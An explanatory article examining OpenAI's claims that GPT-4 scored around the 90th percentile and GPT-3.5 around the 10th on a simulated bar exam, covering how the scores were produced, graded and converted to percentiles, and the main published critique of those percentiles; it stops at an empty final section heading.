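# GPT-3.5's bottom-10% bar exam score and its comparison with GPT-4

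## The bar exam and what OpenAI claimed

On 14 March 2023, the AI company OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model. Such a model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can, as a result, answer questions and write prose. OpenAI's accompanying *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version of the bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers in the United States. GPT-3.5, the previous generation of models, had scored in the bottom 10%. The two scores became a standard illustration of how fast AI was improving.

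In its table of exam results, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), at about the 90th percentile, and GPT-3.5 scored 213, at about the 10th. Outside researchers ran the exam for the company. A percentile depends on the comparison group as well as the score, and the 90th-percentile figure has been in dispute since 2023.

### Who sits the exam and what is in it

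The vast majority of US jurisdictions require would-be lawyers to pass a bar exam. Each state makes its own rules, but many use the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes. According to *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*, a statistics page in NCBE's magazine The Bar Examiner, 41 jurisdictions used the exam in 2023 (39 states, the District of Columbia and the Virgin Islands), and candidates earned 45,458 scores.

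A "bottom 10%" score on the bar exam falls in the bottom tenth of a highly selected group, nearly all of whom have been through law school. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), by the team that tested the models, reports that the typical applicant has seven or more years of education after high school, with a four-year degree followed by an accredited law school. Most applicants also spend time and money on a preparation course, and roughly one in five still fails at the first attempt.

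The exam takes twelve hours over two days and has three parts.

| Part | Content | Points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) | 200 multiple-choice questions | 200 | 6 hours |
| Multistate Essay Examination (MEE) | 6 essay questions | 120 | 3 hours |
| Multistate Performance Test (MPT) | 2 practical tasks | 80 | 3 hours |

Candidates do the written parts on the first day and the MBE on the second. The MBE covers seven subjects, including contracts, torts and evidence, and allows 1 minute 48 seconds per question. For each essay, candidates have half an hour to read a description of a situation, about a page long, and answer three or four questions about the law that applies to it. For each practical task, they have 90 minutes to draft a document that a junior lawyer might write, such as a memo, using only a file of facts and a small library of legal materials they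 are given. The essays and practical tasks together form the essay component of the exam, which is worth 200 points, the same as the MBE.

### What 298 and 213 points mean

The total out of 400 is a scaled score, which means that examiners have converted the raw score to a common scale so that they can compare results from different exam dates. On the MBE, the raw score is the number of right answers, which NCBE converts to a scale from about 40 to 200. According to The Bar Examiner's *The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE)*, the conversion adjusts for difficulty so that no one gains or loses by sitting an easier or harder exam.

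The states grade the written half. In Texas, for instance, graders mark each practical task from 0 to 6, according to the Texas Board of Law Examiners' *Scoring and Weighting the Texas Bar Exam (UBE)*. NCBE then scales the written marks to the MBE so that the two halves of the exam have about the same average and spread. The total score is a whole number that a candidate can transfer from one UBE state to another.

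The totals of 298 for GPT-4 and 213 for GPT-3.5, both out of 400, are the researchers' estimates of what the official process would have produced. No state bar graded either model. Because the scores were converted, they are not percentages of the exam answered correctly, so 298 out of 400 does not mean that GPT-4 got 74.5% right.

Each state sets its own pass mark. When GPT-4 came out the marks ran from 260, in states such as Alabama and Minnesota, to 273 in Arizona; New York and Illinois required 266, and Texas 270. GPT-3.5 therefore failed everywhere, by at least 47 points, and GPT-4 passed everywhere, by at least 25. Slightly older marks make no difference to this. The Bar Examiner's list for 2022 has Colorado, Maine and Rhode Island at 276 and Alaska at 280, all of which 298 still clears. States have lowered their marks since, and NCBE's current list runs from 260 to 270. (The exam itself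 is on its way out: most jurisdictions are moving to a successor, the NextGen UBE, between July 2026 and July 2028.)

If the researchers graded GPT-4's essays too generously, correcting the grades would have to lower its score by more than 25 points for it to fail even in Arizona, and by nearly 40 for it to fail in every state. The claim that GPT-4 passed and GPT-3.5 failed is therefore much safer than any claim about percentiles.

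A candidate can also make up for a poor result on one part with a strong result on another because, as Katz and colleagues note, there is generally no minimum score for any single part. Where the pass mark is 266, someone with 150 points on the MBE needs only 116 of the 200 written points. Passing the UBE is not always enough for a licence, since some states add requirements such as a separate exam in professional ethics.

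### Percentiles and reference groups

A percentile is the percentage of people in a reference group who scored below a given score, so it has no definite meaning unless that group is specified. Suppose a candidate scores 270, which is higher than the scores of seven out of ten people who took the exam in February and four out of ten who took it in July. That score is at the 70th percentile of the February group and the 40th percentile of the July group.

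The invented numbers are fairly close to the real ones. States hold the bar exam twice a year, in February and July. In 2023, 32,793 people earned UBE scores in July and 12,665 in February, according to The Bar Examiner. Most July candidates are taking the exam for the first time, while many February candidates have failed before. In The Bar Examiner's *2022 Statistics Snapshot* (2023), repeat takers make up 19% of candidates nationwide in July 2022 and 56% of those in February.

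February scores are accordingly lower. In 2023, the average UBE score was 260.9 in February and 281.8 in July, on an exam that NCBE scales so that a given score means the same thing on both dates. Adding up the 2023 score distribution in The Bar Examiner shows that about 62% of February candidates scored below 270, compared with about 34% of July candidates.

OpenAI described its reference group only as "test takers." It did not say which sitting of the exam it meant, or whether the group included people who had already failed.

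### How OpenAI presented the contrast

In the abstract of the technical report, OpenAI described GPT-4 as reaching human-level performance on various professional and academic tests, and named only the bar exam. The abstract does not mention GPT-3.5. OpenAI compared the two models in the introduction, placing GPT-4 in the top 10% and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%. It repeated the comparison in the opening paragraph of its launch page, so most readers will have seen the two figures together.

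OpenAI's wording is not consistent. On the launch page, GPT-4 scores "around" the top 10% and GPT-3.5 "around" the bottom 10%, and the table has a tilde before each percentile. In the introduction to the technical report, they score "in" the top and bottom 10%. The difference is slight for GPT-3.5, but "about the 10th percentile" could also mean the 11th or 12th, which would be outside the bottom 10%.

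OpenAI also charted both models' percentiles on each exam, ordering the exams from GPT-3.5's worst result to its best. GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th percentile on the bar exam, which puts that exam near the low end, where a better model has the most room to improve. This order is a sensible way to show improvement, and it makes the bar exam one of the most striking results in the chart.

OpenAI wrote in that chart's caption, "To be conservative we report the lower end of the range of percentiles". A score covers a range of percentiles when many people share it. On the Advanced Placement (AP) biology exam, which American high-school students take, 15% of candidates get the top mark of 5, so a 5 covers the 85th to the 100th percentile, and OpenAI plotted it at the 85th. Eric Martínez's *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), the main critique of the percentile claim, says the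 wording implies that GPT-4's real standing might be even higher.

For the bar exam, though, this caution makes almost no difference. UBE totals come in single points, and few candidates get any given total. In July 2023, about 11% scored between 290 and 299, or roughly 1% for each point. Taking the lower end of the range can therefore shift a percentile near GPT-4's score by about one percentile point. The choice between February and July candidates, which the caption does not cover, shifted the percentile of a score of 270 by almost 30 percentile points.

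OpenAI gave no source for the bar percentile either. In an appendix, it explained how it had scored the other exams and where their percentiles came from. For two mathematics contests, for example, it used published score distributions from the previous year and reported a range. It wrote that the remaining percentiles came from official score distributions, and cited five sources covering the SAT (a college admission test), the AP exams, a biology olympiad and the GRE (a test for graduate school). Martínez checked the references and found nothing about the UBE.

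The appendix has only one sentence on the bar exam, which states that it was run by collaborators at Casetext, a legal technology company, and CodeX, a legal informatics centre at Stanford. The launch page names the four researchers and refers readers to their paper for further analysis.

OpenAI had no obvious official source to cite for "top 10%", and readers in March 2023 had no official table to check it against. As Martínez points out, NCBE did not release UBE percentiles, and almost all states published only pass rates. The Bar Examiner now carries a national distribution for 2023, but it is based on scores available at the end of January 2024, ten months after the launch.

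### How the press and lawyers repeated the figures

The claim still spread quickly. On the day of the launch, the supercomputing trade site insideHPC published *OpenAI Annouces GPT-4, Scores in Top 10% on Bar Exam* (2023), which gave both models' figures in the text. Karen Sloan wrote for Reuters that week that AI could now outperform most law school graduates on the exam. Sloan contrasted this with a finding by two of the same researchers, less than four months earlier, that ChatGPT fell short of a pass. NCBE responded that attorneys have skills from education and experience which "AI cannot currently match". Sean Silverman, a bar exam tutor, attributed the attention to the exam's reputation, saying people would be less impressed by a model that passed a test for high-school students.

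The ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, reported much the same in *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, and compared GPT-4's score with Arizona's 273. Like Reuters, it gave the score as 297, the researchers' figure, which is one point below OpenAI's.

Some reports confused results from the full exam with results from its multiple-choice half. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from the law school where one of the researchers teaches, said GPT-4 had scored 75 percent on the bar exam, enough for the 90th percentile. But 75 percent was its share of right answers on the multiple-choice half, while OpenAI's percentile was for the whole exam. The release also traced GPT-3.5's 10th percentile to an earlier paper that had tested only the multiple-choice half. *GPT-4 Scores at the Top of the Class* (2023), in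 the in-house lawyers' magazine Today's General Counsel, made the same connection. If that were right, GPT-3.5's "bottom 10%" would come from half an exam and GPT-4's "top 10%" from a full one, but OpenAI's table compares full-exam scores for both models.

Even the examiners' own magazine, The Bar Examiner, misreported the scores. In its summer 2023 issue, Andreas Oranje (2023), who directs NCBE's assessment programs, described the 90th percentile as a result on the MBE and attributed the 10th to "GPT 3.0". Oranje reported being "surprised and disappointed" that GPT-4 had not got a perfect score, arguing that anyone with access to all the judicial expertise in the world ought to be able to work out the answers to a bar exam. A note to the article mentions that recent research had questioned OpenAI's claim and refers readers to Martínez.

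## How the scores of 213 and 298 were produced

Both totals come from a study that Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito, Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo ran shortly before GPT-4's release. Bommarito and Katz had already tested text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, on the multiple-choice half of the exam (the MBE) in December 2022 (*GPT Takes the Bar Exam*). It answered 50.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing and an average of 68% for human candidates, according to NCBE's figures.

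The 50.3% came from the best of seven kinds of prompt, the instructions that accompany each question. That prompt asked the model to rank its top three answers instead of choosing one. The right answer was among its first two choices 71% of the time, so its wrong answers were often close. Bommarito and Katz also tried training the model further on 200 practice questions, but it did worse. They thought it quite possible that a model would pass within 0 to 18 months, partly because of anecdotes about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and a model did pass in less than three months.

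### The March 2023 study

For the follow-up, OpenAI gave the researchers early access to GPT-4, and they tested it on all three parts of the exam. For the MBE, they bought a full-length practice exam that NCBE had assembled from official questions. The six essay questions and two practical tasks came from the real July 2022 exam, which state bars publish along with some good answers by human candidates.

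The researchers were independent of OpenAI, but two of them, Gao and Arredondo, worked at Casetext, which stood to benefit from a strong result because it was launching CoCounsel, a legal assistant that ran on GPT-4. In the March draft, Katz and colleagues thank OpenAI's staff for "assistance and feedback" and conclude that "the long-awaited legal force multiplier is finally here". None of this could have much effect on the MBE score, since a computer marked the answers against a key. The researchers used their own judgment to mark the essays, but they put the models' answers online for anyone to check.

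### Which model scored 213

OpenAI attributes the 213 to "GPT-3.5", but Katz and colleagues use that label for a different model. In their paper, 213 is the score of "ChatGPT", an early version called chat-davinci-003-alpha, which got 49.2% on the MBE. Their "GPT-3.5" is text-davinci-003, the model from the December study, which got 45.1%. They report no essay marks for text-davinci-003, so it has no score on the full exam.

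ChatGPT ran on a GPT-3.5 model, so OpenAI's label is not wrong, but anyone who looks up "GPT-3.5" in the paper will find the wrong row. The difference of four percentage points equals roughly six points on the MBE, judging by how the researchers convert other results.

The ChatGPT version that scored 213 also differed slightly from the public one. Each practical task had more than 5,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text), but the public version could handle only 4,096 at a time. OpenAI lent the researchers a version that could handle 8,193. The public version might well have earned fewer than the 37 points that ChatGPT got for this part.

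Text-davinci-003 did worse in March than in December, when it scored 50.3%. Katz and colleagues suggest the scores may have differed because the December figure was for the best prompt and settings, while the March figure is an average, and because the two studies used different practice exams. They cite averages of 42–46% from the December paper's tables, but the tables printed in that paper cover only the best prompt and show 49.5% to 50.3%.

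The change of exam probably matters more, because the March prompts also asked for a ranking of three answers. Between the two exams, text-davinci-003's score fell from 62% to 46% on torts and rose from 35% to 50% on criminal law. Each subject has fewer than 30 questions, so scores can change a lot when the questions change. In their March draft, Katz and colleagues promised final results from three practice exams, but the 2024 journal version still uses one.

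### How the models took the exam

On the MBE, the researchers used two prompts that told GPT-4 to answer as if it were taking the bar exam and to rank its top three choices. One prompt also asked for a justification with legal authority. They ran each prompt three times at each of three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. GPT-4 averaged 75.7% across these 18 attempts.

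This averaging explains why GPT-4's score is 297 in the paper and 298 in OpenAI's figures. Katz and colleagues used the average, and noted that the best combination of prompt and settings would bring the total to "298 or higher". OpenAI seems to have used the best combination for GPT-4, but its figure for ChatGPT is the same 213 that Katz and colleagues calculated from an average. The comparison therefore favours GPT-4 by about a point.

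The tests were zero-shot, meaning the prompts contained no worked examples. OpenAI did include worked examples for the multiple-choice sections of the other exams in its table, so GPT-4 had less help on the bar exam than on most of those exams.

On the written half, the researchers departed further from exam conditions. A human candidate gets all of an essay's subquestions together, but the researchers gave the models the full description of the situation with one subquestion at a time, lightly reworded into a complete sentence. They did this because both models gave more detailed answers that way. They also split up the practical tasks, so each model wrote the first memo in four pieces. Since both models got the same treatment, this is more of a problem for comparing them with people than with each other.

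### Adding up the points

The totals in Katz and colleagues break down as follows.

| Part | ChatGPT's result | Points | GPT-4's result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBE (200 points) | 49.2% right | 116 | 75.7% right | 157 |
| Essays (120 points) | 3.0 out of 6 | 60 | 4.2 out of 6 | 84 |
| Practical tasks (80 points) | 2.8 out of 6 | 37 | 4.2 out of 6 | 56 |
| Total (400 points) | | 213 | | 297 |

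The MBE points are estimates of what NCBE's conversion would give. As a guide, the researchers write that about 62% of answers right becomes 136 points. The estimates cannot be exact for a practice exam, because NCBE recalculates the conversion for each sitting and 25 of the 200 questions on a real exam are unscored trial questions.

The written points are proportional to the average marks. ChatGPT averaged 3.0 out of 6 on the essays, or 50%, which gives 60 of the 120 available points. GPT-4 averaged 4.2, or 70%, which gives 84. The practical tasks work the same way but are worth 80 points.

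On the real exam, by contrast, NCBE scales the written marks to the MBE, so a candidate's written score depends on how their marks compare with other candidates'. Someone with average marks gets a written score roughly equal to the average MBE score, whether the average mark was 3 or 4.5.

The researchers' shortcut gives sensible results near the pass mark. They note that most jurisdictions regard a 4 out of 6 as passing. That converts to 133 out of 200, and doubling it gives almost exactly the 266 that New York requires. Further from the pass mark, the shortcut could give scores that are much too high or too low.

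Suppose, using invented numbers, that MBE scores in some state average 140, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) of 15. Suppose written marks average 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.7. GPT-4's mark of 4.2 is then one standard deviation above average, so it would earn 155 points for the written half instead of 140. If the average written mark were 4.5, the same answers would earn about 134.

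ChatGPT's score is even more sensitive, because its marks are further from a pass. The researchers gave it 97 points for the written half, but it would get about 127 in the first version of this state and 106 in the second. If marks in the second version were bunched twice as closely around 4.5, it would get only about 70. Finding the direction of the real error would require human candidates' marks on the same questions, which the researchers did not use.

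### What the graders saw

The written marks also depend on the grading. In the July 2022 evidence essay, the prosecution in an attempted murder trial wants a police detective to testify as an expert on street gangs. The defence objects that this is improper expert testimony. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified expert's testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case.

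Both models concluded, for similar reasons, that the court should reject the objection. GPT-4 listed all four conditions and applied each to the detective. ChatGPT left out the condition that the testimony must help the judge or jury, and wrote that the detective satisfied "all three prongs". It then discussed Rule 403, on unfair prejudice, which Katz and colleagues consider outside the scope of the question. ChatGPT's answer was slightly longer than GPT-4's, so a reader who did not know the rule could easily have preferred it.

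ChatGPT also made a factual error that the researchers do not mention. It wrote that the detective had identified the defendant as a gang member from a tattoo, but in the question a former gang leader gives that testimony.

ChatGPT stated the missing condition in its next answer, about the tattoo, where it wasn't needed. A human candidate answers all the subquestions in one essay, so a grader might give some credit for a rule stated in the wrong place. The researchers scored GPT-4's whole evidence essay at 5.0 and ChatGPT's at 3.7, the highest essay score for each model.

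GPT-4 made serious mistakes elsewhere. It had trouble dividing the assets of an invalid trust, and it gave a wrong answer about when a federal court can hear a case between citizens of different states. It also misapplied the rule against perpetuities, a part of property law that many human candidates get wrong too. Its lowest essay mark was 3.5, for civil procedure.

### Martínez's tests of the score

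Eric Martínez's critique is best known for its argument about percentiles, but Martínez also replicated the MBE result. Martínez bought the same kind of official questions, followed the researchers' method with two extra temperatures, and ran 50 trials. GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, compared with 75.7% in the original study. Neither the temperature nor the choice between the two original prompts made a significant difference.

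Martínez then tried prompts that differed more. With only the words "Please answer the following question" before each question, GPT-4 averaged 70.9%, which Martínez converts to about 150 points. With the best of the original settings plus several worked examples, it averaged 79.5%, or about 164 points. If the written points stay the same, the total ranges from about 290 to 304. GPT-4 passes everywhere at either end of that range, but its score of 298 depends partly on the prompt.

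Martínez ran these trials only on GPT-4, so they leave ChatGPT's 116 points on the MBE unchecked.

The essay marks are harder to defend. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded the answers by comparing them with published good answers from human candidates. Martínez objects that they do not report using a rubric, although NCBE gives official graders a list of the issues in each question and guidance on marking them. The good answers are a poor substitute, because only the state bar knows what marks they got. Maryland's examiners say they are not average passing answers, but not necessarily perfect either.

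The two researchers also report no training in grading the bar exam. Official graders receive training and go through calibration, in which they all mark the same 30 anonymous essays and compare results until they agree on what a 4 or a 5 looks like. The researchers had no equivalent, and they do not report hiding from themselves which model wrote each answer. A grader who expects GPT-4 to be better may mark it more generously, which would affect the comparison between the models as well as the comparison with people.

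Katz and colleagues had anticipated some of this in their March 2023 draft. They accepted that any such grading involves "inherent variability", but said that other lawyers had independently given "blinded samples" of the answers marks as high as theirs or higher. They thought their marks were unlikely to be wrong enough to change the conclusion that GPT-4 had passed.

In the 2024 journal version, which cites Martínez's critique, Katz and colleagues reworded this passage but did not change the marks. They now write that they could not replicate NCBE's process, and that they debated each mark and tried to be "somewhat conservative". They still mention the other lawyers, but now say they reviewed "selected samples", and they have removed the words "blinded" and "independently". This account is more candid, but it makes the outside check look weaker than it did in the draft.

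Grading errors are unlikely to have changed which model passed. Under the researchers' conversion, GPT-4's average written mark would have to drop from 4.2 to below about 3.5 to fail in any jurisdiction, and ChatGPT's would have to rise from 2.9 to about 4.3 to pass in any. An error of a few tenths of a mark is quite plausible, though, and each tenth changes the total score by more than three points.

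### Had GPT-4 seen the questions before?

A model may do well on an exam because the questions were in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. To check for it, OpenAI took three random 50-character snippets from each exam question, ignoring spaces and symbols, and searched GPT-4's training data for exact matches. It reports contamination rates of 0% for the bar exam, 39% for the LSAT (the law school admission test) and 73% for AP US History. Matches do not seem to have helped GPT-4 much, since it did better on the LSAT questions that had no match.

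OpenAI acknowledges that its method can miss a question if the wording in the training data differs slightly. This could well happen with bar questions, because tutors and students discuss them at length in their own words. OpenAI also did not check the much smaller dataset it used to fine-tune GPT-4 after the main training, though it thinks that dataset is unlikely to contain any particular question.

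OpenAI's table of detailed results mistakenly gives the number of questions on the bar exam as 400, which is the number of points. Readers therefore can't tell from the table how many questions OpenAI searched for, though the mistake doesn't show that the search itself went wrong.

In the journal version, Katz and colleagues say that they worked with OpenAI to check every question for contamination. But only OpenAI could run that check, and it has not disclosed how it put together GPT-4's training data. Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) tested smaller models on the same MBE questions in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*. They describe large commercial models such as GPT-4 as "essentially black boxes", but they could not rule out contamination for their own models either, even though anyone can download and run those.

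OpenAI published no contamination figures for ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had seen some of the questions, its real ability would be lower than its score of 213 suggests, so it would still have failed.

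## Where the scores fall among human test takers

### The footnote and the Illinois charts

The most likely source for OpenAI's percentiles is a footnote in the March 2023 draft by Katz and colleagues. They used "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration" to place ChatGPT "below the 10th percentile" and GPT-4 "approaching the 90th percentile". They wrote that the chart was generally available online, but did not name it.

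Both of OpenAI's versions are slightly more flattering. A score approaching the 90th percentile is just outside the top 10%, and a score below the 10th percentile could be at the 9th or the 1st.

NCBE published no UBE percentiles, so the chart must have come from somewhere else. The best-known charts are from Illinois, which published a percentile for each score on its own, similar exam until it adopted the UBE in July 2019. *UBE Percentiles*, a page by the bar exam preparation company JD Advising, recommends an Illinois chart as the closest available guide.

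The footnote fits the Illinois chart for February 2019. Martínez reports in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* that 290 is at the 85th percentile on that chart and 300 is at the 90th, which puts 298 at about the 89th. On the July 2018 chart, the last one for a July exam, 298 is only at about the 68th. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) also names February 2019 as the researchers' benchmark. The exam described as "recent" was therefore four years old, and it was not the UBE.

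A February chart would have been easy to use by mistake. JD Advising dates its chart to 2018 without giving a month, but the percentiles it quotes (the 9th for 230 and the 44th for 260) are those of February 2019. It also says that percentiles don't change much from year to year. That is roughly true for the same month, but *February 2019 MBE Percentiles* (2019), a bar exam tutor's blog post, puts an MBE score of 140 at the 49th percentile for July 2018 and the 73rd for February 2019.

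As in 2022, the difference comes from the mix of candidates. In February 2019, about 62% of candidates nationwide were repeat takers, compared with 23% in July, according to Reshetar (2022), NCBE's director of assessment and research.

Repeat takers only partly explain the lower February scores. First-time takers in February averaged 135.6 on the MBE, almost ten points less than first-time takers in July. Reshetar suggests that some of the February first-timers had put off the exam or graduated at an unusual time.

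Illinois has the same pattern. The Bar Examiner's *First-Time Exam Takers and Repeaters in 2025* reports that repeat takers made up 71% of the state's February candidates and 18% of its July candidates.

The Illinois charts are a fair guide to the UBE despite their age. They place a score of 270 at the 58th percentile in February and the 37th in July, close to the 2023 national UBE figures of the 62nd and the 34th. The month used in the footnote is a much bigger problem than the state or the year.

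### Martínez's estimate for first-time takers

A July chart still includes repeat takers, and someone who fails one July and retakes the exam the next is counted in both years. Martínez therefore wanted to compare the models with first-time takers only. Nobody had published a score distribution for that group, so Martínez built one from averages and pass rates.

First-time takers in 2019 averaged 143.8 on the MBE, according to Reshetar. Because NCBE scales the written half to the MBE, Martínez used 143.8 for both halves and estimated an average of 287.6 for the whole exam.

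To estimate the spread, Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. On such a curve, the share of people below a given score depends only on how many standard deviations the score is above or below the average. New York's pass mark and first-time pass rate are both public, and together with the average they determine the standard deviation. If 27% of first-time takers fail, the pass mark of 266 must be 0.617 standard deviations below the average of 287.6. That gap is 21.6 points, so one standard deviation is 21.6 / 0.617, or 35 points.

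Martínez doesn't report the standard deviation, but a value of 35 reproduces the percentiles in the paper. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.30 standard deviations, above average, which puts it at about the 62nd percentile of the curve. GPT-3.5's score of 213 is 74.6 points, or 2.13 standard deviations, below average, which puts it below the 2nd percentile.

Martínez used the standard deviation of NCBE's published distribution of July MBE scores, a little under 18 points, for both halves of the exam.

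Martínez also estimated how the models compare with first-time takers who passed, by removing everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. If F(x) is the share of all first-time takers who score below x, the share of passers who score below GPT-4 is

(F(298) − F(270)) / (1 − F(270)) = (0.617 − 0.308) / 0.692 = 0.45

This puts GPT-4 at the 45th percentile of passers, the figure in Martínez's results section. The abstract gives the 48th, which elsewhere in the paper is the percentile for a score of 300, so the abstract probably uses a rounded score.

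The table gives all of Martínez's estimates. "Written" means the essays and practical tasks together.

| Compared with | GPT-4 overall (298) | GPT-4 MBE (158) | GPT-4 written (140) | GPT-3.5 overall (213) | GPT-3.5 MBE (116) | GPT-3.5 written (97) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois 2019 | 90th | 95th | 69th | 2nd | 10th | 1st |
| July takers, Illinois 2018 | 68th | 86th | 48th | 1st | 7th | 0th |
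| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd | 2nd | 6th | 0th |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th | 0th | 0th | 0th |

GPT-4's overall percentile falls by half between the top row and the bottom one, although its answers are the same in every row. It is stronger on the multiple-choice half of the exam than on the written half, where it scores slightly below the average first-time taker.

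### GPT-3.5 was well inside the bottom 10%

GPT-3.5's overall percentile hardly depends on the comparison group. It is at the 1st or 2nd percentile in every group that includes people who failed. Among people who passed, it is at the 0th percentile, as any failing score would be. The percentile varies so little because few people score near GPT-3.5's 213, while many score near GPT-4's 298. A candidate who improves from 220 to 230 overtakes only 2% of the July group, compared with 11% for one who improves from 290 to 300.

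OpenAI's statement that GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10% is therefore true, but "about the 10th percentile" overstates its rank. GPT-3.5 would have needed about 231 points on the February chart or about 242 on the July chart to reach the 10th percentile, 18 to 29 more than it got.

GPT-3.5 reaches the 10th percentile only once in the table, for its MBE score among February takers. OpenAI might have used that figure by mistake, but it could equally have rounded "below the 10th percentile" to "about the 10th".

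### How much the assumptions matter

Martínez's calculation is risky because it combines a national average with one state's pass rate. The same pass rate would imply a standard deviation of about 43 instead of 35 if New York's first-time takers averaged five points more than the national figure, and about 27 if they averaged five points less.

This makes little difference to the result. GPT-4's score is so close to the average that its percentile would range only from the 60th to the 65th. GPT-3.5 would be between the bottom 1% and the 4th percentile. An earlier version of *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* derived the standard deviation from the Illinois July chart instead and put GPT-4 at the 63rd percentile.

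Martínez describes the comparison group as first-time takers in July, but 143.8 is the average for both of the year's exams. The July average was 145.1. Using it would lower GPT-4 slightly, to about the 59th percentile.

The standard deviations are also slightly inconsistent. In Martínez's table of first-time takers, an MBE score of 130 and a total of 260 are both at the 22nd percentile, and the other rows match almost as closely. This could only happen if nearly everyone did equally well on both halves of the exam. Some people are better at one half, so totals should be less spread out. With a correlation of 0.75 between the halves, for instance, the standard deviation of the total would be about 33, which would leave GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile but drop GPT-3.5 to the 1st.

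Martínez also assumed that first-time takers' MBE scores are as spread out as those of all July takers. They are probably less spread out, because the July group combines first-time and repeat takers, whose averages were 16 points apart in 2019. Adjusting for this gives a standard deviation of about 16 and moves GPT-4's MBE score from the 79th percentile to about the 81st. GPT-3.5's score would fall from the 6th to about the 4th.

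The normal curve is least reliable for very low scores. Removing repeat takers, who tend to score lower, should lower GPT-3.5's percentile, but in Martínez's estimates it rises from the 1st to the 2nd. Illinois candidates may have been stronger than the national average, or the curve may overestimate how many people score very low. Either way, the difference between the 1st and 2nd percentile means little.

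Among passers, the least reliable estimate is the 15th percentile for GPT-4's written score. Martínez calculated it by removing everyone with a written score below 135, half of 270. But candidates can pass with a lower written score if they do well enough on the MBE. Since GPT-4's written score of 140 is just above the cut-off, leaving those passers out lowers its percentile. Martínez acknowledges that it is implausible to assume all passers scored at least 135, but argues that the errors on the two halves of the exam should cancel out on average. Even if they do, the 15th percentile for the written half is probably too low.

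These percentiles assume that the researchers marked the written answers accurately, which is by far the biggest uncertainty. Martínez calculates that scoring nine fewer points on the written half would move GPT-4 from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th on that half. Nine points is less than 0.3 of a mark on the six-point grading scale.

Scaling could matter as much as grading. ChatGPT earned 127 written points in one version of the invented state described earlier. That would bring its total to 243, which is around the 10th percentile of both July takers and first-time takers, and around the 20th of February takers. The MBE score is better evidence that GPT-3.5 was in or near the bottom 10%, because it doesn't depend on how someone grades an essay. On that half of the exam alone, GPT-3.5 was at the 6th or 7th percentile of first-time and July takers.

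### The researchers' reply

Martínez's paper first appeared in May 2023. That month, Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic. They said anecdotal evidence suggested that law students had learned less during the pandemic, so GPT-4 would presumably rank higher among more recent candidates.

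Their first reason concerns GPT-4's score rather than the comparison group. The March draft doesn't describe discarding any marks, though Katz and Bommarito may have meant the outside lawyers' marks, some of which were higher than their own. GPT-4 would have needed a total of about 320 to reach the 90th percentile on the July chart. With the same MBE score, that would require an average written mark of about 4.9 instead of 4.2. Nothing in the draft suggests that the marks were that much too low.

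The second reason would have the right effect if recent candidates had scored lower, but July scores hardly fell. The average MBE score in July 2019 was 141.1, which doubles to 282.2, while the average UBE score in July 2023 was 281.8. The comparison is rough because some states use the MBE without the rest of the UBE. February averages did fall, but this only makes February candidates a weaker comparison group for GPT-4.

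Neither reason answers Martínez's main objection, that the February chart mostly covers people who had already failed. Katz and Bommarito agreed with Martínez that any conversion to percentiles is difficult without regularly published score distributions. They also promised to correct "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version of their paper.

Katz and colleagues give the totals of 297 and 213 in the main text of the 2024 journal version without converting either to a percentile. They still write that GPT-4's "high MBE percentile" gave it room for a lower written score. Calling the percentile high is fair for any of Martínez's groups, since GPT-4's MBE score is at the 69th percentile even among passers.

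### Which group to use

July takers are the natural comparison group for estimating how GPT-4 would have ranked if it had sat the exam, because the essay questions and practical tasks it was given came from the July 2022 exam. Among them, GPT-4 ranks at about the 68th percentile. NCBE has chosen the same kind of comparison for the NextGen UBE, the successor to the current exam. According to Schwartz (2026), NCBE's head of psychometrics, score reports for the new exam will include a "Percent Below" figure, the percentage of candidates in the same sitting who scored lower.

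Schwartz warns against comparing these figures across sittings. The February chart would be the right one for a question about February candidates, but nobody who quotes "top 10% of test takers" seems to mean that group.

First-time takers are a better group for comparing a model with new law graduates, since each person should appear only once. The group still includes a few repeat takers because states usually count only attempts within their own borders, as The Bar Examiner notes, so someone who failed in Ohio can be a first-time taker in Illinois. Most readers probably imagined a comparison with first-time takers, which puts GPT-4 at around the 60th percentile.

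According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez prefers to compare GPT-4 with first-time takers or, for anyone who wants a comparison with "an actual lawyer", with people who passed. But counting only first-time takers who passed leaves out the many lawyers who failed once and qualified later. Reshetar reports that 91% of 2019 graduates from accredited law schools passed within two years. Including people who passed on a later attempt would probably raise GPT-4 somewhat above the 45th percentile, because they tend to have lower scores.

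A percentile among passers is also a weak measure of legal skill. Martínez points out that candidates gain almost nothing professionally from scoring above the pass mark, whereas a higher LSAT score can get them into a better law school. A candidate who passes with 275 may simply have stopped studying sooner than one who passes with 300.

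## How large the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was

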